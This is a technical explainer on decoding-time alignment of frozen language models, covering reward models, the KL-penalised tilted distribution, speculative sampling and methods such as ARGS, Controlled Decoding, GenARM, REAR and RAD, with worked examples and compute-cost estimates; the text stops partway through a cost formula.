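# External Reward Models During Decoding: Their Cost and the Methods That Do Without Them

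## Decoding, reward models and speculative sampling

Decoding-time alignment methods steer a large language model, called the target model, while it generates text. The more common way to make a model helpful or harmless is further training, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Decoding-time methods leave the weights frozen and change only how each next piece of text is chosen. Most of them use a second network, a reward model, to score text during generation. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, describes these scores as a stand-in for human judgment. A few newer methods replace the reward model with a small language model, using techniques from speculative sampling, which was designed to speed up generation.

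### Writing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. One run through the network, a forward pass, takes the text so far and yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Generation is a loop: run the network, draw a token from those probabilities, append it, run the network again. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the answer y, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

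π_target(y|x) = π_target(y₁|x) · π_target(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π_target(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

A 128-token answer therefore takes 128 passes, which must run one after another because the input to each pass includes the token that the previous pass produced.

Within a pass, the attention layers let each token draw on the tokens before it. Each of these layers computes three vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares the newest token's query with all the earlier keys, and the strength of each match determines how much of the corresponding value goes into the result. Earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so serving software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache takes a lot of memory. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts it at about 500 KB per token for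 Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, which adds up to tens of gigabytes for long inputs.

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt in one pass because the text already exists, but it generates new tokens one at a time. The first phase is called prefill and the second decode. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes prefill as parallel and often limited by arithmetic, and decode as sequential and limited by memory. The memory limit comes from the model's weights. During decode, the chip must fetch every weight from memory for each new token and uses it only once per fetch, which leaves the arithmetic units idle, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

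Suppose a model has 8 billion weights at two bytes each, or 16 GB, and runs on a chip that moves 2 TB per second and performs 300 trillion operations per second. Fetching the weights takes 8 milliseconds and must be repeated for each token the model writes, so writing 128 tokens takes at least one second. Reading the same 128 tokens in one pass requires only one fetch. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per weight per token, comes to 2 trillion operations and takes about 7 milliseconds, much of which can overlap with the fetch. Reading is therefore on the order of a hundred times faster than writing.

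The hardware study *SPAD* (2025) halved the number of cores in a simulated Nvidia H100 chip, and each decode step took only 22% longer. The time would have nearly doubled if arithmetic had been the constraint. Servers can use some of the idle computing capacity by batching, which advances many users' answers in one pass so that they share each fetch of the weights. Batching helps less with attention because the chip must read a separate KV cache for each answer.

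Besides being fast, one pass over a finished text gives the model's next-token probabilities at every position, and so the probability that the model would have written exactly that text. A large model can use little compute to check what a smaller one has written, and speculative sampling depends on this.

### From pairs of answers to a score

People can often say which of two answers they prefer when they could not easily write a model answer themselves. Reward models exploit this. The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the preferred one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of answer y₁ beating answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

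P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts a network so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). When the scores are equal, the predicted probability that y_w is preferred is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If y_w scores 2 higher than y_l, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13, but if it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. The pairs that the network ranks wrongly by a wide margin therefore change it most.

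The reward model is usually a language model with one part added. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common design, in which a small linear layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number. According to Lambert, developers mostly go through the preference data only once, since further passes tend to overfit. Such a reward model is an entire language model, with weights to store and forward passes to run. It is called an external reward model when a system keeps it alongside the target model and calls it during generation.

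A score of 3.9 means nothing by itself, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization*, along with the more useful result that the shift doesn't change the best policy under the objective below. If one answer scores 1 higher than another answer to the same prompt, the model predicts that people would prefer it 73% of the time. Comparing scores across prompts depends on a convention, such as the common one of shifting scores so that they average zero.

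A second limit, which matters more for decoding, is that the standard reward model learns from complete answers and scores them at the end, so it has not learned to score partial ones. Lambert describes two related models that do score partial answers. A process reward model learns from labels that record whether each step of a solution is correct, which may differ from whether the solution is making useful progress. A value function predicts the reward that the rest of the answer will bring, given the text so far. Its training targets usually come from continuations that the current model generates, so they change when that model changes.

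### Reward with a KL penalty

Maximising the score alone would be a mistake, because the reward model is only a proxy, and the highest-scoring text may be text on which it is wrong. The usual objective therefore charges a price for departing from the original model. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over answers,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

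This is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much likelier P makes them than Q does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is then to find the distribution π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_target)

where E_π denotes the average over answers drawn from π, and β > 0 sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where pure maximisation would collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

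The solution has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Define

π*(y|x) = π_target(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_target(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Now write out the KL term and gather everything under a single average:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_target) = −β E_π[log(π(y|x) / (π_target(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z(x) π*(y|x), so the right-hand side becomes

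β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*. Hence the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_target(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is the tilted distribution, the target model's probabilities reweighted towards answers with high reward. Some papers, including *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), write the factor as exp(βr), where β is the reciprocal of the β used above.

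Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with target probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and after normalisation they become 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The target model itself has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so it scores 0.70 on the objective. Always choosing the third answer gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39. The tilted distribution scores 1.03. A lower β makes the tilt stronger. The third answer has probability 0.80 at β = 0.5, but 0.23 at β = 10, close to its original 0.2. An answer that the target model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

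Sampling from the tilted distribution is much harder than writing it down, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵⁷⁰ answers of 128 tokens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, avoids this problem by adjusting the model's weights until its ordinary output approximates π*. Decoding-time alignment aims for the same distribution, or one near it, without changing the weights.

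### Speculative sampling

Speculative sampling began as a way to speed up decoding and does not involve reward. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), from Google Research, and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), from DeepMind, introduced the method independently. (The two papers use p and q in opposite senses.) The method works because a language model can process many existing tokens in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time. A draft model, much smaller than the target model and with the same vocabulary, generates several tokens in sequence, and the target model then checks them in a single pass.

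1. The draft model writes K tokens one after another, and the system records the probability π_draft that it gave to each token in the vocabulary at each position.
2. The target model reads the text so far plus the K drafted tokens in a single pass. This yields K + 1 distributions: its own view of each drafted position and of the position after the last.
3. The system goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts each with probability min(1, π_target/π_draft), where both probabilities are those of the drafted token given the text before it. A token that the target model likes at least as much as the draft model does always passes.
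4. At the first rejection the system throws away that token and everything after it, since the later tokens continued a text that no longer exists. It draws a replacement from the positive part of π_target − π_draft: negative differences count as zero, and the rest are rescaled to sum to one.
5. If all K tokens pass, the system draws one more from the last of the target model's distributions, which the same pass has already supplied.

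Each round yields at least one token and at most K + 1, for one pass of the target model.

The output follows the target model's distribution exactly, however poor the draft. An example with a three-token vocabulary shows why. Suppose the text so far is "I would like some", and the draft model gives "coffee" too high a probability.

| Token | Draft probability | Target probability | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Added by replacement | Total |
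|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| coffee | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft proposes coffee 60% of the time, and half of those proposals are rejected, so a rejection occurs with probability 0.3. The differences between target and draft are 0.2 for tea, −0.3 for coffee and 0.1 for water. Setting coffee to zero and rescaling the rest makes the replacement tea with probability 2/3 and water with probability 1/3. Multiplied by the 0.3 chance of a rejection, this adds 0.2 to tea and 0.1 to water, which brings both to their target probabilities. If the replacement were drawn from the target distribution instead, coffee would end up at 0.39 rather than its target of 0.3, because it could be drawn again after being rejected.

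The same argument holds in general. A token is accepted from the draft with probability min(π_target, π_draft) or chosen as a replacement with probability π_target − min(π_target, π_draft), and these add up to π_target. Because this holds at every position given the preceding text, it also holds for whole answers. Chen and colleagues note that the distributions match only up to hardware rounding errors. In their tests, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla solved 45.1% of programming problems with ordinary sampling and 47.0% with speculative sampling, which they treat as equivalent.

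Under the standard rule, the draft model affects how fast the text is generated but not its distribution. The acceptance rate, the sum of min(π_target, π_draft) over the vocabulary, is 0.7 in the example. The chance of rejection, 0.3, is the total variation distance between the two models, which measures how little their distributions overlap. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, prove that no other rule of this accept-or-replace type has fewer rejections on average while keeping the target's distribution. Raising the acceptance rate with the same two models therefore requires giving up exactness or adding something, such as several drafts at once.

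The time this saves depends on the acceptance rate α and on c, the time for one draft pass as a fraction of one target pass. Leviathan and colleagues assume for simplicity that acceptances are independent and equally likely, and derive an average of (1 − α^(K+1))/(1 − α) tokens per round and a speed-up of that number divided by 1 + Kc. Chen and colleagues' draft model took 1.8 milliseconds per token against Chinchilla's 14.1, so c is about 0.13. With K = 4 and α = 0.7, the formula gives 2.8 tokens per round and a speed-up of 1.8. The speed-ups they measured at K = 4 ranged from 1.9 on news summaries to 2.5 on code, where the next token is often easy to guess. At α = 0.1 the formula gives 0.74, which is slower than using no draft model, and no choice of K raises it above 1. Under the standard rule, a draft model that differs sharply from its target can therefore slow decoding, though the output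 remains correct.

The gain also depends on idle arithmetic units, because work on rejected tokens is wasted and the total number of operations rises even as the time falls. A server that already fills its chips by batching has few idle units left. Geuter and colleagues cite measurements in which EAGLE-2, a later speculative system, delivered up to 50% fewer tokens per second at large batch sizes than the target model did alone.

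Speculative sampling thus reproduces the target model's distribution, whereas alignment requires the tilted distribution, which depends on a reward. Most decoding-time methods get this reward from an external reward model that they call throughout generation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise this approach in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* because it requires too many calls to either the target model or the reward model. They instead train the small draft model on human preferences and change the acceptance rule so that the target model's check preserves those preferences. The questions are how much computation a reward model adds during decoding and whether a draft model can replace it.

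## Why a frozen model needs a reward signal while it writes

The case for consulting a reward during generation can be set out in four steps:

1. The target model's weights stay fixed, so its distribution over answers to a given prompt is fixed too.
2. That distribution does not already match the preference that the answers should satisfy.
3. The tilted distribution π* depends on the reward r.
4. Sampling from π*, or from something near it, therefore requires an input that depends on r while the system is producing the answer.

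π* equals π_target only if r gives the same score to every answer that the target model might produce. Otherwise, π* depends on information that π_target lacks, which must come from another source. For example, if two users send the same question to the same frozen model, and one wants a brief answer while the other wants a long one, a single distribution can't suit both.

A frozen model needs some source of reward while it writes, but that source could be a sentence in the prompt or a second language model instead of an external reward model.

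### Reasons for leaving the weights alone

A developer can freeze a model by choice instead of training a preference into its weights, but a customer who reaches the model through a provider's interface can't train it. The methods available to that customer depend on what the interface returns. Best-of-N, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, needs only sampled text, but methods that choose individual tokens also need the next-token probabilities.

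Papers most often give the cost of training as the reason to leave a model frozen and guide it during decoding. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) objects that reinforcement learning is unstable and expensive, and that developers must repeat it whenever the reward model changes. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) points out that a team able to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters may be unable to fine-tune one with 70 billion.

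Preferences also differ between users and change over time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) notes that retraining may be needed for each application, each user population and each change in safety requirements. The paper's method scores answers by r − λc, where r is the reward and c is a second model's estimate of harm, and uses a small set of prompts to choose λ. Developers can then adopt a stricter safety rule by changing λ, without changing the model's weights.

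A frozen model may well produce good answers, but sampling alone doesn't show which ones are good. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) treats producing a good answer and identifying it as separate problems. If the model gives a good answer with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) log(1/ε) independent samples include at least one good answer with probability at least 1 − ε. For γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, 24 samples are enough. Picking out a good one requires labelled examples, and the paper proves that for yes-or-no rewards, finitely many examples suffice exactly when a quantity called the alignment dimension is finite. This is the largest number of answer pairs for which the rewards under consideration allow every combination of winners. If any preference is possible, the dimension is infinite, and no finite set of labels is enough to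 determine which answers to new prompts are good, even with more samples from the frozen model.

### A reward from the model's own probabilities

The second step of the argument, that the model's probabilities lack the preference, is the one most open to challenge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, rank answers without any trained reward model. They describe the preference in a short text p, such as a statement that the user dislikes games, and compute the probability of each candidate answer twice, with p in the prompt and without it. The score is

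S(y) = (1 − λ) log π_target(y|x) + λ log π_target(y|x, p)

which can be rearranged as

S(y) = log π_target(y|x, p) + (λ − 1) log(π_target(y|x, p) / π_target(y|x))

The ratio measures how much the preference text raises the probability of an answer. At λ = 1 the ratio has no effect, and at the default of λ = 20 its weight is 19. Suppose one answer has a log-probability of −36 with the text and −35.5 without it, while another has −40 and −42. With the text, the model would write the first answer about 55 times as often as the second. Their scores are −45.5 and −2, so REAR returns the second.

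The justification comes from reinforcement learning. Any language model is optimal for some reward, which equals β times its log-probabilities plus terms that depend only on the text so far. Subtracting the reward implied by the model without p from the reward implied by the model with p leaves the log-ratio. The extra terms cancel over a complete answer, apart from a constant that all candidates share. Zhang and colleagues define the preference reward as this difference in their proof, so the decomposition holds for any model and any text. Experiments are needed to find out whether the difference tracks what a user wants.

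The experiments suggest that it often does. The main ones use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with 16 candidates per prompt. In one test, GPT-4.1 graded whether answers respected a preference the user had stated. Always taking the most probable token scored 67.0, asking the same model to judge its own answers with a yes or no scored 69.0, and REAR scored 74.1. A tree search that applied the REAR score line by line reached 77.7, even though the extra terms don't cancel when the candidates are unfinished. When the conversation only implied the preference, the scores dropped to 12.0 without REAR, 16.2 with it and 19.1 with the tree search.

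Zhang and colleagues also compared REAR with Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, an external reward model about the same size as the target model. Under best-of-N, REAR did better on three of four tasks. The comparison may favour REAR because the tasks test preferences specific to one user or situation, while Skywork-Reward was trained on pooled preference datasets, as Wu describes.

In a further experiment on 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 82.6% when the model was instructed to act as a rigorous mathematician, but only to 74.8% when it was instructed to write creative fiction. The paper concludes that REAR responds to a real match between instruction and task. However, the model also generated the candidates under the supplied instruction, so this control cannot separate better selection from better candidates.

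REAR can therefore replace an external reward model in best-of-N when someone can put the preference into words and the target model already responds to those words. It can't use a preference that exists only as thousands of human choices between answers, with no written description of what the preferred answers have in common. If the text hardly changes the model's probabilities, the ratio is close to 1 for every candidate and doesn't help rank them. REAR also doesn't supply a distribution for the next token. The second step of the argument should claim only that the model's distribution given the prompt alone lacks the preference. The conclusion still holds because the system uses p and processes each answer a second time.

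### What counts as an external reward model

A reward model is external if it is trained separately from the target model, has its own complete set of weights stored alongside the target's, and runs after the system receives the prompt and before it returns the answer. Best-of-N's reward model meets the third condition even though it starts scoring only after the candidates are complete, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) also describes Best-of-N as using an external reward model. A reward model used only for training fails the third condition. REAR fails the first two because it has no separate reward weights to train or store.

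A value head is harder to classify. It is a reward model's small scoring layer, attached to the target model. A developer can train it separately while keeping the rest of the model fixed, but it needs the target's forward pass to score anything and adds very little computation, so it is not external. It is also tied to one target, because its scores would be meaningless on another model's internal states. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites DIRECTOR, which learns the scorer jointly with the language model to reduce delay. With joint training, the language model is no longer frozen.

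Adapters are harder to classify. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model by training few parameters, keeps each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin ones. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, and an adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4%. A server can store the shared weights once and switch the adapter on for the reward model and off for the target. Since the adapter is not a complete set of weights, it fails the storage condition. But it changes the internal states, so scoring needs its own forward pass and KV cache, much as a separate model would. A method can therefore avoid an external reward model in the strict sense and still do most of the extra computation. Xu and colleagues trained one of their reward models with LoRA, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model that it later guided.

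### Choosing a token before the reward arrives

A language model must choose its first token before a reward model has a complete answer to score. For example, the first token might be A or B, each with probability 0.5 under the target model. A rewarded ending follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The tilt factor exp(r/β) is 3 for rewarded endings and 1 for the rest.

| Answer | Target probability | Tilt factor | Product | Tilted probability |
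|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewarded ending | 0.45 | 3 | 1.35 | 0.675 |
| A, other ending | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| B, rewarded ending | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| B, other ending | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

The products add up to 2, which is Z(x). The two answers that begin with A have a combined probability of 0.7, so the optimum starts with A 70% of the time, although neither first token earns any reward by itself. A system that waited for the reward would leave the first token at 0.5 and could tilt only the ending. Even if it tilted the ending perfectly, it would reach a rewarded ending 61% of the time, compared with 75% under the optimum.

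The same calculation works for any unfinished answer. Write y_≤t for its first t tokens and y_<t for the tokens before the t-th. To find the optimum's probability of starting with y_≤t, add up the tilted probabilities of all the answers that begin that way:

π*(y_≤t|x) = π_target(y_≤t|x) · E[exp(r(x, y)/β) | y_≤t] / Z(x)

The average E runs over completions written by the target model. The value function is this average converted back to the scale of the reward:

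V(x, y_≤t) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β) | y_≤t]

Dividing the expression for t tokens by the one for t − 1 tokens gives the rule for the next token:

π*(y_t|x, y_<t) = π_target(y_t|x, y_<t) · exp(V(x, y_≤t)/β) / exp(V(x, y_<t)/β)

In the example, exp(V/β) is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 after A and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 after B. Before the first token, exp(V/β) is 2. The rule gives A a probability of 0.5 × 2.8/2 = 0.7, which matches the table.

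A system with this value function, V, could sample from the tilted distribution exactly, one token at a time. But computing V requires averaging over every possible completion. Chittepu and colleagues call the exact next-token distribution intractable for this reason and state that token-level reward-guided methods don't match it. Those methods differ mainly in what they use in place of V.

### ARGS and the scoring of fragments

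ARGS, from 2024, takes the simplest approach and applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text. At each step it does the following:

1. The target model computes its next-token scores, and the system keeps the k most probable tokens.
2. The system appends each of these tokens to the text so far, and the reward model scores the k resulting fragments.
3. Each candidate token receives its score from the target model plus w times the reward of its fragment.
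4. The system appends the token with the highest total, or draws one at random with probabilities that rise with the totals, and starts again.

The weight w corresponds to 1/β. In the main tests, Khanov and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, k = 10, w = 1.5 and answers of up to 128 tokens. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% compared with always taking the most probable token. When GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts, it rated ARGS better or tied 64.33% of the time.

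The GPT-4 comparison is better evidence than the gain in average reward, because the reward model that computed the average had also guided the text, so some increase was to be expected. A percentage gain also depends on the score's zero point, which is arbitrary. Average reward rose with the weight w up to a point and then fell. The ARGS paper suggests this may be because a large weight favours short-term reward. ARGS is still used as a baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* ran it with k = 25 and weights of 0.5 and 1.

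The main objection to ARGS is that a reward model trained only on complete answers may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones, as *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves. In the two-token example, a reward model could rank all the complete answers correctly and still score the partial answer "A" at −5 and "B" at 5, which would lead ARGS to choose B.

The theorem describes what training permits, but a real network may still score many fragments sensibly. The GPT-4 result suggests that ARGS's reward model did so to some extent. ARGS did worse in later tests by Xu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method. It won 24% of comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the preference into the weights, and lost 71%. They also found that its long answers often turned into gibberish.

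One remedy is to train the reward model on fragments. People find it hard to compare unfinished answers, so *A Critical Look* gives each fragment the label of the answer it came from. These labels are noisy, since a poor answer may begin well, but the noise averages out over many comparisons. Suppose annotators in the two-token example compare answers beginning with A against answers beginning with B, and pick at random when both endings are equally good. The A answer wins 90% of the time, so training pushes the score of "A" above that of "B", which is how a value function would rank them.

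Another remedy is to finish the answer before scoring it. This gives the reward model complete answers, like those it was trained on, but requires generating a lot of extra text for every token chosen. Xu and colleagues tested a shortened version of one such method, Transfer-Q, which extends each of 10 candidate tokens by 20 more. It won 31% of its comparisons with DPO, slightly more than ARGS did.

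### Learning the value of an unfinished answer

Controlled Decoding, from researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, trains a network called a prefix scorer to predict the expected reward of an unfinished answer, so the model doesn't have to work through possible completions while it writes. The paper describes two ways to train this network. The first, adapted from an earlier method called FUDGE, has the target model write complete answers, scores each with the reward model and trains the network to predict that final score from every prefix. The paper's own version, CD-Q, uses the fact that the expected reward at one point is the average of the expected rewards one token later, weighted by the target model's probabilities. It trains each prediction to match that average, except the last, which it trains to match the actual reward. CD-Q can learn from answers that another model wrote, though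 it still needs the target model's probabilities during training.

During generation, the system multiplies the target model's probability for each token by exp(V/β) and rescales. This has the same form as the exact rule, but V here is the plain expected reward instead of β log E[exp(r/β)]. In the two-token example, the factors are 3^0.9 = 2.69 and 3^0.1 = 1.12, which give A a probability of 0.707, compared with 0.7 under the exact rule. The difference is trivial at this strength but grows as the tilt becomes stronger. With a tilt factor of 100, the exact rule chooses A 89% of the time and the expected-reward rule 98%. Later tokens will be tilted too, which makes B a better choice than its expected reward suggests, and the expected-reward rule does not account for this. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the usual one over whole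 answers.

The prefix scorer can also score blocks of text. The base model writes K alternative continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and the process repeats. The experiments used the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base model. When the reward was the length of the answer, choosing among 6 blocks at a time matched best-of-N, which chooses among N complete answers, with N set to 50. For helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing token by token improved little on the baselines. Choosing by block improved on them substantially but did not match best-of-N, and the same was true of summarisation.

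Part of the weakness came from the scorer. On test data, the reward model correctly identified which of two complete answers people had preferred 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the prefix scorers. The paper suggests noisy training data as a possible cause. Still, the scorer transferred to other PaLM 2 models without retraining and performed about as well as best-of-N.

The reward model is needed only during training, but the prefix scorer in these experiments was another fine-tuned PaLM 2 model that ran alongside the target. The scorer meets all three conditions for an external reward model.

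### Scores for steps and for tokens

Process reward models, which score individual steps, are another way to address the fragment problem. They suit mathematics better than conversation, because a mathematical solution divides into steps that an annotator can check, while in conversation it is often unclear what a correct step would be. If A and B in the example were both valid first steps, a process reward model could score them equally and leave the probability of each at 0.5, although one leads to a rewarded ending nine times as often as the other.

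GenARM instead changes the form of the reward model so that it scores every token. Its autoregressive reward model is a language model, π_r, and the reward of an answer is the log-probability that this model gives it:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁|x) + log π_r(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π_r(y_T|x, y_<T)

Training uses the ordinary preference data and the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to these sums multiplied by a constant. Human labels still concern whole answers, and training spreads the credit over the tokens. To generate, the system combines the two models' next-token distributions:

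π(y_t|x, y_<t) ∝ π_target(y_t|x, y_<t) · π_r(y_t|x, y_<t)^(1/β)

Each model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, so there is no need to try candidate tokens one by one. The multiplication only makes sense if the models share a vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues prove that rewards of this form are as expressive as general rewards. Subtracting log Σ_y exp(r(x, y)) from any reward r gives the logarithm of a probability distribution. The subtracted amount is the same for all answers to a prompt, so the preferences and the tilted distribution do not change.

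The theorem applies to whole answers, however, and the token-by-token rule is a further approximation. In the two-token example, with β = 1 and one rewarded and one unrewarded ending after each first token, the proof's construction gives each rewarded answer a probability of 3/8 under π_r and each of the others 1/8. A and B then both receive 1/2 from π_r, so the rule leaves A at 0.5 when the optimum is 0.7. These halves come from summing over endings without accounting for how likely the target model is to write each one, which is the information that the value function supplies. In practice, π_r starts from an existing language model and trains for only one to three passes over the data, so it may not match this idealised case closely.

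Reward-guided decoding has produced good results in practice. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts judged by GPT-4, GenARM won 65% of comparisons against ARGS and lost 26%. It won 48% and lost 45% against DPO, which trains the target model, so the two performed roughly equally. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a frozen 70-billion-parameter model and recovered more than 70% of the improvement that the larger model gained from DPO training.

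GenARM also beat best-of-N with 16 answers at every model size tested. But best-of-N beat Controlled Decoding on helpfulness and summarisation, and Chittepu and colleagues found best-of-N the strongest of the inference-time methods they tried under a safety constraint. These comparisons used different reward models, tasks and judges, so it is still unclear whether steering each token produces better answers than ranking finished ones.

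To guide a model by several preferences at once, GenARM needs a separate autoregressive reward model for each. *PARM* (2025) replaces these with one model whose parameters adjust to the desired balance, and *UniARM* (2026) has the same aim. These reward models still need their own training and run alongside the target model, but each is itself a language model that gives a probability for every possible next token, as a draft model does.

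## The computation a reward model adds

Papers often report the overhead of reward-guided decoding as a single number, such as a slowdown. That number combines three kinds of overhead. The target model may generate extra candidates that the user never sees, the reward model must score them, and generation may have to wait for the scores before it can continue. Best-of-N generates and scores extra candidates but waits for scores only once, at the end. ARGS generates a single answer but scores and waits at every token. Removing the reward model eliminates the scoring and the wait for it, but a method that generates ten answers per prompt still needs the computation to generate all ten.

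### Counting tokens for one prompt

A network does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, so the number of tokens that pass through each model is a simple measure of computation. For example, in plain decoding, a target model that reads a 200-token prompt and writes a 128-token answer processes 328 tokens.

In best-of-10 with a 200-token prompt and 128-token answers, the target model processes the prompt once, stores it in the KV cache and generates ten answers from it, for a total of 200 + 10 × 128 = 1,480 tokens. If the reward model shares no computation between candidates, it processes the full prompt with each answer, for a total of 10 × 328 = 3,280 tokens.

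A method that scores ten candidate tokens at every position, as ARGS does, sends only 328 tokens through the target model. At the t-th position, however, the reward model reads ten fragments of 200 + t tokens each. Over the whole answer this comes to

10 × (128 × 200 + 1 + 2 + … + 128) = 10 × (25,600 + 8,256) = 338,560 tokens

If the reward model keeps its own KV cache, it processes the 200-token prompt once and then only the ten new tokens at each of the 128 positions, for a total of 200 + 128 × 10 = 1,480 tokens.

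The table also includes a rough time estimate. It assumes both models have 8 billion weights and run on the chip from the earlier example, which takes 8 milliseconds to fetch the weights and performs 300 trillion operations per second. The estimate ignores software overhead and the time to read the KV cache, so a real system would be slower.

| Method | Tokens in the target model | Tokens in the reward model | Estimated time |
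|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 328 | 0 | 1.0 s |
| Best-of-10 | 1,480 | 3,280 | 1.2 s |
| Ten candidates scored at every token, no cache | 328 | 338,560 | 19 s |
| Ten candidates scored at every token, with a cache | 328 | 1,480 | 2.1 s |

The token counts are poor predictors of running time. In best-of-10, the reward model processes 69% of the tokens but takes about 15% of the time, because it reads finished text in one pass, while the target model needs 128 passes to write it. Batching lets the target model write all ten answers in about the time it would take to write one.

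Caching cuts the number of tokens the reward model processes by a factor of 229, but it cuts the model's time only by a factor of 17, from 18 seconds to 1. The arithmetic for ten new tokens takes half a millisecond, while fetching the reward model's weights takes the chip 8 milliseconds. Processing the same 1,480 tokens in a single pass over finished text would take 0.08 seconds. Almost all of the remaining second therefore comes from splitting the work into 128 passes, each of which must finish before the target model can continue.

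These times apply to one user on an otherwise idle chip. On a busy server, other users' requests already occupy the arithmetic units, so the chip time a request uses depends more closely on its token count. Best-of-10 processes 4,760 tokens instead of 328, or 14.5 times as many, although a lone user would wait only about a sixth longer.

### Keeping a cache for the reward model

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) introduces RAD, a method that scores text token by token and caches the reward model's earlier computation. The reward model is unidirectional, so each token draws only on earlier ones and the model can keep a KV cache just as the target model does. In a bidirectional network, every token also attends to later ones, so adding one token changes the internal states of the whole text and the network must process everything again.

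At each step, RAD takes the k most probable tokens from the target model. The reward model processes each one, using cached activations for the preceding text, and returns a score ρ between 0 and 1. The system multiplies each token's probability by exp(ρ/β), rescales the results to sum to 1, and samples a token. (Deng and Raffel write the factor as exp(βρ).) Over m steps, caching reduces the number of tokens the reward model processes from the order of km² to the order of km.

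RAD also trains its reward model to score incomplete text. Each training text has a label, such as its degree of toxicity, and the model learns to predict that label from every prefix. The loss weights each prefix by its length, so for a text of four tokens the squared errors count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Errors on short prefixes count less because the first words often reveal little about the rest.

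Deng and Raffel estimate the cost in arithmetic operations per generated token. A network with N weights, not counting its embeddings, needs 2N operations plus a term for attention, which stays below 1% of the total here because the texts have fewer than 50 tokens. RAD therefore multiplies the cost of plain decoding by

1 + k N_reward / N_target

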